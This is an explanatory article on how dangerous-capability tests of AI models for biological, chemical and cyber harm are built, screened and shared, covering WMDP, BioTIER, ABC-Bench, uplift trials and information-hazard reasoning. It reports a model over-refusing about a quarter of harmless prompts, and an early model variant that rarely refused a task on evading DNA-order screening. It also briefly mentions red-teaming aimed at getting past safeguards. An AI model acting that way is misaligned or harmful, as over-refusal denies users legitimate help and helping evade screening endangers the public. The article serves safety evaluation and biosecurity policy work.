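# Screening and sharing tests of dangerous AI capabilities before publication

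## What these tests contain and why publishing them is difficult

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The harms considered here are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AI developers use the results to decide which safeguards a new model needs before they release it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several large developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon.

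To test whether a model can explain something dangerous, someone has to write down the dangerous question and usually the right answer. A thorough test of weapons knowledge can therefore be a document that someone planning an attack would want to read. Its makers have to decide how much of it to publish and who may see the rest.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) distinguishes the harm a model is able to cause from its tendency to cause it. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what the model is able to do. The paper lists nine capabilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and long-term planning. Some of these tests are harder to publish safely than others. A test of deception seldom contains anything that would help someone deceive, but a test of weapons knowledge may include a good deal of information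 useful for making a weapon. Most of the experience so far comes from biology, and testers have paid less attention to chemistry, as Bengio and colleagues note.

### The main kinds of test

The simplest kind is a multiple-choice knowledge test. A harmless item might ask which of four temperatures kills baker's yeast: 5, 20, 35 or 60 °C. (The answer is 60.) *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. Software can mark the answers, so the test is inexpensive to repeat on every new model, but writing WMDP cost more than $200,000. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because it may still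 be unable to combine what it knows in the right order.

A refusal test measures whether a model declines a request, regardless of whether it could have answered. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144, which are harmless questions such as (to invent an example) how a flu vaccine prepares the immune system. Across 52 models, the share of the 398 refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also refused almost a quarter of the prompts it should have answered. A refusal test is somewhat safer to handle than a knowledge test because it needs no answer key, but it still contains a list of questions that experts would rather nobody asked.

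In an agentic task, the tester gives a model a goal and software tools rather than just a question, then marks what it produces. One of the three tasks in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is to write a script that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology. The model gets instructions, a programming environment, web search and a simulator of the robot. A program then checks whether the script runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% in all ten runs. Nine human experts averaged 20%, though Liu and colleagues suspect that the focus on coding understated the biologists' ability. They also tried the task on a real robot with an older OpenAI model, and the DNA was assembled correctly in all three attempts.

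Uplift studies test human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as, most commonly, a change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group the internet and another group the internet plus an AI model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The first task was to prepare fifteen dilutions of a harmless yellow food dye, accurate to within 5%. Later tasks stood in for the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

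That result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished in either group that the study could easily have missed a real effect. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps, and much stronger models have appeared since. The difference was large on computer-based tasks, which require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

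The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, counts red-teaming as another method. Experts probe a model interactively, often trying to get past its safeguards. The exercise may have no fixed set of questions to publish, but it produces transcripts.

### The parts of a test and the people who handle them

A test includes much more than its questions. As a harmless stand-in, suppose the authorities feared secret sourdough baking and wanted to know whether a chatbot could help a beginner do it. The evaluation material, meaning everything the test contains or produces, would look something like this.

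| Part | In the sourdough test | Who mostly handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: an account of who might do harm, how, and where they would get stuck | A beginner with an ordinary kitchen who cannot keep the starter alive | Test makers and the specialists they consult |
| Source documents | Baking manuals and forum posts | The experts who write the items |
| Items | "My starter smells of acetone and will not rise. What should I change?" | Test makers, then whoever runs the test |
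| Answer key | "Feed it more often." | Test makers, then whoever runs the test |
| Scoring rubric | One point for each step that a baking plan gets right | Expert graders or grading software |
| Model transcripts | Everything the model wrote in reply | Whoever runs the test, often the developer |
| Scores | 70% of items right | Developers and government institutes; often the public too |

When the test is about a pathogen instead of bread, several of these parts become more worrying than the questions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which the company gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of its model Claude with the safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key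 steps, and such a rubric is by itself a checklist of those steps. The transcripts may be worse, since they can contain a capable model's full answers to the questions experts consider most dangerous. The release policy of *BioDisclose* (2026), another biomedical safety test, keeps complete high-severity responses and unredacted high-risk prompts out of open repositories.

Even a score can reveal which dangerous topics models will answer questions about. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every question on one theme among their high-risk prompts. They published the finding but replaced the theme's name with a code.

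Four groups pass this material between them. Specialist organisations write many of the tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed both BioTIER and ABC-Bench. AI developers write their own tests and run other people's. Shevlane and colleagues argue that nothing can replace this internal work, because a developer's staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. They also bring knowledge that companies lack, since governments, according to Anthropic, better understand what hostile groups are planning. Outside researchers, at universities and elsewhere, are usually the last to get the material and work with whatever the others publish or agree to share.

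### What openness gives

Anyone can run a public test, so other researchers can repeat a developer's result, compare models from different companies on the same questions, and find flaws in the questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting (2025) makes much the same case and adds that disclosure helps the public trust the results.

Openness also helps people who build safeguards. Li and colleagues focused on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. To check whether this worked, researchers need questions to put to the model before and after the change. Li and colleagues argued that the lack of a public set of questions was holding back this line of research.

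Keeping tests private also makes them harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, included results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that readers could not easily interpret those results, partly because they could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or something harder. Government testing can raise the same problem. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (September 2026) reported that the framework for the US government's voluntary tests of new models was still confidential, so outsiders could not say what standard companies were supposed to meet. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet good enough to rule out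 a given harmful capability, so a bare assurance that a model passed is not worth much.

Some scrutiny is possible without publishing the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the group got access to an OpenAI model three weeks before its release. An early variant, running without its outer layer of biological filters, rarely refused a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Liu and colleagues leave the prompt for their own screening-evasion task out of the ABC-Bench paper. But when a test stays private, only the few people who have seen its questions can notice if they are poor.

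### Hazard, contamination and law

The reasons for withholding test material are hazard, contamination and legal restrictions. They are worth considering separately because a test that avoids one of these problems can still have another.

Publishing these tests is difficult partly because some of the material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. This is the reason most people think of.

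Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, makes the score misleading because the model may already have seen the answers. It affects harmless tests as much as dangerous ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an internal test called Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Secrecy matters here even if the results are harmless, because once they are published, a model may have seen them in training, and the test no longer measures prediction.

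Legal limits apply to running some tests as well as to publishing them. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study how far AI helps with weapons development may inadvertently break national security laws or conflict with the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. Researchers therefore often measure help with similar but harmless procedures instead. Export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain technical information abroad, also complicate posting datasets online, and a lawyer may well object to an item that a biologist considers harmless.

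The remedies differ too. Removing a virus's name from a question may make the question less hazardous, but a model trained on the rest can still gain an unfair advantage. Publishing one example and keeping the others private tells readers a good deal about a test and does little damage to its validity, provided the example is safe and legal to print. Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy; the Frontier Model Forum mentions proprietary datasets alongside hazardous ones. An outsider who knows only that a test is private cannot tell which reason applies.

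### From private tests to a mixture

Outsiders saw little of this work in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's list of biology tests with some public documentation, which does not aim to be complete, has three entries for that year and fifteen for 2024. Early in 2024, Li and colleagues objected that existing evaluations of dangerous capabilities were private, manual and very specific. They argued that testing a few particular routes to harm could not show that a model was safe across all the others, and that outsiders could not build on private tests.

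WMDP, released in March 2024, is a public set of questions that its makers judged to be close to hazardous knowledge without giving it away. They left out questions that expert reviewers found especially hazardous and took legal advice on export controls, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement by the Center for AI Safety, which convened the project.

By 2026, groups differed in how much of their tests they published. WMDP is open to anyone. ABC-Bench, which major AI companies already use, was published without one of its prompts. Hong and colleagues published their uplift study after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had assessed the risks and authorised publication. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* made the release of a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats conditional on an information-hazard review. BioTIER's prompts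 go only to organisations that ask for them and have a record in AI safety research, but its scores are on a public dashboard. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the group now reruns the test regularly to see how refusals change after a model's release. Developers often publish only a description and a result for their internal tests, such as Bio-Probe.

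## When information is too hazardous to publish

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to cover both instructions for making a poison and the ending of a detective novel, and it sets no minimum for how likely or serious the harm must be. Almost any biology test contains information hazards in this sense, so a test maker cannot use the label alone to decide what to leave out.

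Bostrom used the term attention hazard for cases where pointing people towards a dangerous possibility can raise the risk, even if every fact about it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must work out which of many possible methods would succeed. If experts single out a few as especially worrying, they save that person much of the search.

Warnings about a kind of weapon can interest an attacker in it. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), Japan took the international agreement that renounced biological weapons after the First World War as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and went on to develop its own. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, by Bakerlee and Alexanian, cites a 1999 email in which an al-Qaeda leader said the group became aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept worrying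 aloud about how simple they were to produce. Neither case shows that the warnings made a weapon easier to build.

Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" is wide enough to include commercial secrets, though in biosecurity the term nearly always means the risk of misuse. Bostrom separates "enemy hazard", where information strengthens someone who means harm, from "intellectual property hazard", where a rival firm gains from a company's private knowledge. The same set of test questions can carry both risks, because an attacker could learn something from it that endangers the public, and a competitor could copy it at the expense of the company that paid for it. A company that cites only the risk to the public may still be glad to avoid the commercial one.

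### The argument for withholding an item

Suppose a reviewer wants to keep one question, with its answer, out of a published test. The argument has five premises:

1. The item would help an attacker.
2. The attacker could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
3. A likely attacker would find the item in the published test and be able to use it.
4. The expected harm is greater than the benefit of releasing the item.
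5. Withholding the item would keep the information from spreading.

Each of these factors is a matter of degree, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. For example, a small chance of helping an attacker may make information too hazardous to publish if the harm would be enormous. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discussed most of the same factors for AI research in general, after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

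A single test item can significantly help an attacker, even though making a weapon also takes materials, equipment, money and practical skills that scientists seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues say that one piece of information is less hazardous when many others are missing. But the piece that people find hardest to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. Information can also replace other resources. For example, a baker who cannot afford a temperature-controlled cabinet for sourdough benefits from learning that an oven with only its light on will work. A reviewer therefore has to know where attackers usually get stuck, and a biologist who knows the science but has never thought about weapons programmes may not know this.

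### The "already public" objection

Much of the material in a biology test comes from journals and textbooks, so an attacker could apparently find it without the test. The journal *PLOS One* used similar reasoning in 2018 when deciding whether to publish a paper on making horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. Its review committee concluded that the paper gave no new information that specifically enabled anyone to make smallpox, because the methods had already worked for other viruses. The committee also expected benefits for vaccine development and unanimously supported publication.

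Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) called the committee's claim misleading. The researchers had overcome several obstacles that had not come up in earlier work on smaller viruses, so their paper did add something. The word "specifically" also obscured the possibility that a method that works for one virus will work for its close relatives. A paper can use only familiar techniques and still provide new knowledge of how to make them work together.

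Some virologists thought the horsepox paper was no great technical advance. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that even if they were right, it was unwise to put the full instructions in one manuscript. Gathering scattered facts, which test reviewers call compilation, saves the reader the work of finding them and recognising which ones matter. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, made a related point about publicity. Specialists in synthetic biology already knew that such viruses could be made, but most other people would not have made the connection until news articles spelled it out.

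Esvelt also described citing public hazards as a "tragedy of the commons". Each link or citation does very little harm, but together they make dangerous details easy for everyone to find. In the article, Esvelt complains that certain encyclopedia pages summarise such details, but deliberately leaves out the references.

The objection still holds for a lot of material. Withholding a fact that every undergraduate learns protects nobody, and it makes the test worse. Lewis and colleagues suggest that to count as highly hazardous, information should add significantly to what is already *widely* available. This is a better standard than whether the information has ever appeared in print, because a detail published in one obscure paper may still add significantly to what is widely available.

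Researchers sometimes argue, similarly, that holding a result back achieves nothing because somebody else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think that people deciding whether to publish should ignore this and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise, each group can justify publishing by saying that another group will.

Bakerlee and Alexanian add that delaying disclosure can be worthwhile. Suppose one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next thirty years, and that it will become widely known in ten years whatever anyone does. Revealing it today means thirty years of exposure instead of twenty, an increase of half. If the risk grows in proportion to time, the total rises by half of 5%, or 2.5% of its original level, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%. Bakerlee and Alexanian give the increase as 2.5 percentage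 points, which is too high. This calculation leaves out any defences that people might develop during the extra ten years because they knew about the design.

### Attackers' skill, the benefits of release and the chance of leaks

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of responses from eleven biosecurity experts, includes an argument against worrying about who reads general warnings. An attacker clever enough to exploit new biotechnology can probably read the scientific literature and will learn nothing from a general warning. Someone without that ability may learn something from it but will find it very hard to act on.

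The trouble with this argument is that some attackers are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe them as being in a "Goldilocks zone", and they gain the most from publication. How many there are depends on the information. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that the horsepox work would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. The difficulty would presumably not stop a capable state laboratory, though such a laboratory may not need the paper.

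Some attackers read journals. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory but never managed the large-scale release it wanted, so the literature alone was not enough. Whether an attacker would bother with a set of test questions is less certain, because the questions would have to offer something the literature does not, such as an expert selection of what matters most.

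AI may be widening the Goldilocks zone. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before chatbots could explain a technical paper to a beginner. In the uplift study of computer-based biology tasks, novices did much better with AI than without it. An answer that only a trained biologist could have used in 2020 may now be usable by someone with much less training.

The benefits of release are easiest to see in computer security, where researchers regularly publish the flaws they find in software. They usually warn the manufacturer first, and it can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that other fields work the same way. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible.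 The problem can be even worse in biology, because some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against.

A dangerous-capability evaluation falls somewhere between these cases. Nobody can quickly patch human immunity, but a developer can change how its model responds without the public seeing the dangerous prompt. For example, SecureBio's warning to OpenAI about the DNA-screening task was enough to bring about a safer version. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* recommends taking as few steps towards an actual biological hazard as needed to show the problem. For a test maker, that may mean reporting that a model answered correctly but not printing its answer.

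Secrecy can still do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013 in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. Because there seemed to be no treatment, the researchers kept the toxin's genetic sequence out of public databases, which made it harder for other groups to develop one or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Errors in a private test item can also persist because outsiders cannot easily check it.

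Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure may have been the better choice for the toxin, whose worst plausible use was a terrorist attack rather than a global catastrophe. They set a higher bar for disclosing the mousepox experiment of 2001, in which Australian researchers trying to control mice made a virus that killed vaccinated animals, because applying the same idea to smallpox could threaten civilisation. When reviewers are unsure how hazardous an item is, Lewis and colleagues favour caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. This is reasonable for a single item, but applying it to every doubtful item could remove most of the hard questions and leave a test that no longer measures anything useful.

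Even a well-founded decision to withhold something may fail. Other people can rediscover the idea, and if many people know it, any one of them can reveal it (the unilateralist's curse). Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom notes that an enemy who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues consider a late and very public argument over suppression especially harmful, because attackers can learn from it which findings experts fear.

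These are mostly reasons to decide early and quietly. Ideas can also take longer to emerge than people expect. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Darwin arrived at natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did. Whether a test item can be kept private depends largely on where it came from. If the test developers worked out the answer themselves and have shown it to three colleagues, they can probably keep it private. If they copied it from a manual that is free to download, the answer is already public, and they can hide only their interest in it.

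### Four hard cases

A fact already in journals can still be an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, which does not require the fact to be new or secret. The hazard depends on how much the test adds. For example, the temperature at which a starter grows best is an ordinary fact in a baking manual, but including it in a test of whether AI could help secret bakers hints that specialists think bakers get stuck on it. Every item in a dangerous-capability evaluation carries some of this risk, because the test's designers chose it for its connection with harm.

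A test question can give away information even without its answer, because questions contain assumptions. "How warm should the starter be before its second feeding?" tells a beginner that there is a second feeding and that temperature matters. Bostrom's definition, read strictly, doesn't cover questions, since they are neither true nor false, but his term "idea hazard" fits. A general idea may be all that a well-prepared person needs, even without the details. A multiple-choice question gives away more, because one of the options is correct. Removing the answer key also protects very little if a chatbot will supply the answer, and some of the models tested with BioTIER refused few of its dangerous prompts.

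A list of topics that experts worry about may contain no technical information, and its risk comes almost entirely from the attention it draws to them. The risk depends on the list's length and detail. Bakerlee and Alexanian are comfortable discussing official lists of controlled organisms, which are long, well known and public. They are also comfortable saying that some DNA suppliers fail to screen their orders, but they regard a list naming those suppliers as hazardous. In 2024, they thought it safe to discuss language models' knowledge of classic biological weapons, including published ways of measuring it, but did not think the same of information about models' ability to devise new weapons. By that standard, a short ranking of experts' newest fears would be among the most hazardous lists a test maker could publish.

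A correct answer that only an expert can use can still be hazardous to publish. Lewis and colleagues observe that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in the hands of a terrorist who cannot act on it. Publication changes little if every expert able to use the answer already knows it, but it is worrying if the answer would save a competent but ordinary specialist months of failed experiments. Reviewers who have amateurs in mind may overlook such an answer because it looks too technical for amateurs to use.

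### Where practitioners disagree

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, chose experts it considered trustworthy and established, so their answers show a range of opinion but not how common each opinion is. The experts disagree about whether talking about threats inspires attackers. Expert 11 is particularly worried about this, and recalls that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Expert 5 is much less concerned, and thinks that exciting stories about killing a billion people from a garage attract dangerous people, while an accurate account of the expense, delays and likelihood of getting caught would put them off. Part of the disagreement is about whether attackers lack ideas or ability. A list of topics is a serious hazard if they lack ideas, but if they have plenty of ideas and little ability, reviewers should worry more about detailed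 answers.

The experts also disagree about how much harm secrecy does. Expert 7 thinks that excessive caution now causes much bigger problems than carelessness, and that a few people have gained a great deal of influence by controlling what others may know. When Expert 7 has enough information to check these people's reasoning, Expert 7 finds too many mistakes to trust them with that control. Expert 5 complains that the US government will not give the people who screen DNA orders a full list of the sequences it considers dangerous. Expert 8, by contrast, is irritated by colleagues who find an alarming paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Yet Expert 8 also dislikes some of the secrecy, and notes that governments often keep quiet about suspected weapons programmes for diplomatic reasons rather than because the facts are dangerous.

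Opinions about what is too hazardous to publish can also change with technology. Expert 1 recalls that in 2004 a US National Academies report favoured making all genetic sequences of pathogens public. Now that DNA synthesis is more accessible, Expert 1 would not publicise the sequences of newly found viruses that could cause a pandemic. Reviewers may need to reassess a test item a few years after approving it.

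A deeper objection is that reviewers should not sort information into "safe" and "unsafe" at all. Expert 3 finds the division unhelpful because telling a small group is very different from issuing a press release. Expert 6 might give national security officials the details, give other biosecurity specialists a more general account of the risk, and leave misuse out of a public talk. Lewis and colleagues also say there is no clear line between the two kinds of information, partly because the hazard depends on who might misuse it.

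They are right about how to assess hazard, but a test maker must still decide whether or not to put each item on the open internet, where anyone can get it and the test maker cannot take it back. Finer distinctions are useful mostly for the items that stay off the internet.

In the RAND working paper, Atanda and colleagues reserve the term "information hazard of concern" for information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Researchers score the likelihood and severity of harm from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. At the lowest level, the work goes ahead without restrictions. A likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 would lead to publication without the methods or sensitive data. At higher levels, researchers either share results only with selected people who need them or do not carry out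 the research. One member of RAND's expert panel doubted how well even selective sharing would work, because information is very hard to control once a government has it.

The grid is least reliable for the events biosecurity specialists fear most. It puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same lowest likelihood category, although the expected harm from the second is a hundred times greater. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise reviewers to treat unlikely catastrophes with special care and to estimate expected harm directly where they can.

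## Safer questions that stand in for hazardous ones

A test maker who judges a question too hazardous to publish can sometimes replace it with a proxy question, a safer one that a model will probably answer correctly if it has the hazardous knowledge and incorrectly if it does not. The public multiple-choice test WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of proxy questions.

### How WMDP's questions relate to hazardous knowledge

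Li and colleagues sort knowledge by hazard into green, yellow and red. Green knowledge is general and worth keeping in any model, such as the fact that ransomware is malicious software. Red knowledge is what an attacker wants, such as instructions for making smallpox or attacking a power grid. Yellow knowledge lies between them and includes expert-level virology and reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its finished code). WMDP's questions are all meant to be yellow. Li and colleagues hope that a model's score on them indicates how much red knowledge it has, and that removing the yellow knowledge will remove the red as well.

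Yellow questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something hazardous. The table adds a harmless example of each, treating how to bake a sourdough loaf in an ordinary kitchen as the hazardous knowledge.

| Relation | Example from WMDP's design | Sourdough version |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor: people usually need to know it first | Research on enhanced pathogens, which comes before developing new viruses | "Why does acidity slow yeast down?" |
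| Neighbour: it belongs to the same topic but is less sensitive | Questions about obtaining or making chemicals that stop near the boundary of what is sensitive | "How often should you feed a ginger-beer culture?" |
| Component: it is one part of the whole | The trigger mechanism of a cyberweapon | "How can you keep steam in a home oven?" |

These relations can fail in different ways. Someone who does not know why acidity slows yeast down probably cannot rescue a failing starter, but many chemists know why and have never baked. A precursor question is therefore better at ruling hazardous knowledge out than at showing that a model has it. A neighbour question works only if models tend to learn the two subjects together, and a model trained on a lot of text about home brewing might answer questions about ginger beer well but fail on bread. A model may also answer every component question correctly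 and still be unable to combine the components. Many components of a cyberattack are also useful to defenders, so Li and colleagues chose ones that are mainly offensive.

The coverage is also uneven. For biology, Li and colleagues used a threat model that runs from choosing an agent, through designing, building and testing it, to releasing it. They based their questions about release on the history of past weapons and attacks because they thought anything further was too sensitive. They also decided that a public test could not safely list every worrying area of biology. The test therefore has gaps where the hazard is greatest, and a model that knew an unusual amount about the missing topics could still get an ordinary score.

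### A test of the proxy with 122 withheld questions

While preparing WMDP, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information, about one in eleven of those they would otherwise have published. They kept the 122 as a private held-out set to compare with the public questions. If WMDP is a good proxy, a model that loses the knowledge behind the public questions should also do worse on the private ones.

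They tried this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones. Li and colleagues' unlearning method retrains a few layers to minimise

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

Here L_forget is the average squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a fixed vector that points in a random direction. Reducing it scrambles the activations so that later layers cannot use them. L_retain is the average squared distance between the model's new and original activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia. Keeping it small protects the model's other abilities. The number α sets the balance between the two.

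After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's score on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model's accuracy on the 122 private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous biological knowledge.

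The proxy passed this test. It would have failed if the private score had stayed near 60% while the public score collapsed, because unlearning would then have removed the knowledge that was safe to ask about and left the more dangerous knowledge in place.

But the test had only 122 questions, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A moderate difference between the two sets could easily have gone unnoticed. The test also covered only one model, before and after one kind of unlearning. To show that WMDP scores track hazardous knowledge in general, researchers would need to compare many models with different abilities and training.

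The two sets of questions also came from the same project, and the hazardous text for unlearning came from papers that Li and colleagues had used to write WMDP's biology questions. If the private questions drew on those papers too, unlearning would have affected both sets directly. Unlearning also affected more than hazardous knowledge. It preserved college-level biology but greatly lowered the model's score on introductory virology. A model that struggles with any question about viruses will do badly on both sets, whether or not scores on the public questions track hazardous knowledge.

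Li and colleagues ran this comparison only for biology. They did not try unlearning chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The private biology questions are also a proxy. They test more sensitive knowledge, but a model that answers them correctly may still be little help to someone in a laboratory.

### Right answers without the knowledge

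A more ordinary fault in WMDP is that a model can get some of the questions right without knowing the subject. Suppose an item in the sourdough test offers the answers "its colour", "its weight", "the bowl" and "fresh flour replaces the sugars that the yeast has used up". Most people would choose the last one without seeing the question.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. It also found that three language models shown only the answer options scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, about twice what guessing would give. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

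All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly (31.81%). If their correct answers had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on only about 180 questions, so the models were probably responding to the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 questions aside and called the remaining 868 "robust".

A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 52.79% on the full set, 73.33% on the shortcut questions and 43.20% on the robust ones. Removing the shortcut questions therefore cuts its lead over guessing from about 28 points to 18. Another of their models, trained on text from which they had filtered out most of the relevant biology, still got 49.14% of the shortcut questions right.

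The 405 questions still have some value, since a model trained on some virology may identify the one true statement among four. The other 868 may still contain clues that these three models missed but a stronger one could find. O'Brien and colleagues also made a version in which the model never sees the options together. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrects for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. They had to drop 197 questions that need the options side by side, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

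Shortcuts also weaken the evidence from the 122 private questions. If the question writers left similar clues in both sets, Zephyr-7B could have scored about the same on each before unlearning, even with little hazardous knowledge.

Even a low WMDP score is reassuring only if the model has to rely on memory. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a separate test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models trained on filtered text did well when given the abstract containing each answer. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore be more helpful than its WMDP score suggests. O'Brien and colleagues point out, though, that a person with the same search tool could find the document without the chatbot.

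### Harmless procedures in place of dangerous ones

Laboratory studies use harmless procedures as proxies for hazardous ones, partly to stay within the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls these benign proxy tasks and gives synthesising a medicine and growing low-risk bacteria as examples.

The result can depend heavily on which harmless procedure researchers choose. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the novices' tasks included growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. AI helped most clearly with growing cells. Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. AI made no clear difference to joining DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. If Hong and colleagues had used only cell growth as their proxy, they might have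 concluded that AI gives novices substantial help, whereas they would have found no clear benefit if they had used only the DNA task.

They also left out parts of the real problem. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, the DNA task was simpler than it often is in practice, and nobody had to run the steps together as one project. These omissions could bias the result in either direction. The trial understates AI's value to an attacker if AI is good at helping people find suppliers, but overstates it if novices usually fail when they try to combine the steps and AI cannot prevent that. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that tests of biological and chemical risk in general may either underestimate or overestimate it.

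Written tests gave very different results for models from about the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI scored 41.3% on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 10.4% for novices without AI and 31.0% for experts without AI. Only ten people took the written tests in this study, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

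Even within the computer-based study, a change in the set-up may have altered what one task measured. Participants in a long virology exercise received the scientific paper that described the method. Those with AI scored 53.4%, slightly below the 58.2% scored by those without it. The researchers suspect that AI's advantage disappeared because the exercise had become a test of understanding a paper instead of finding one.

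### Moving closer to agents of concern

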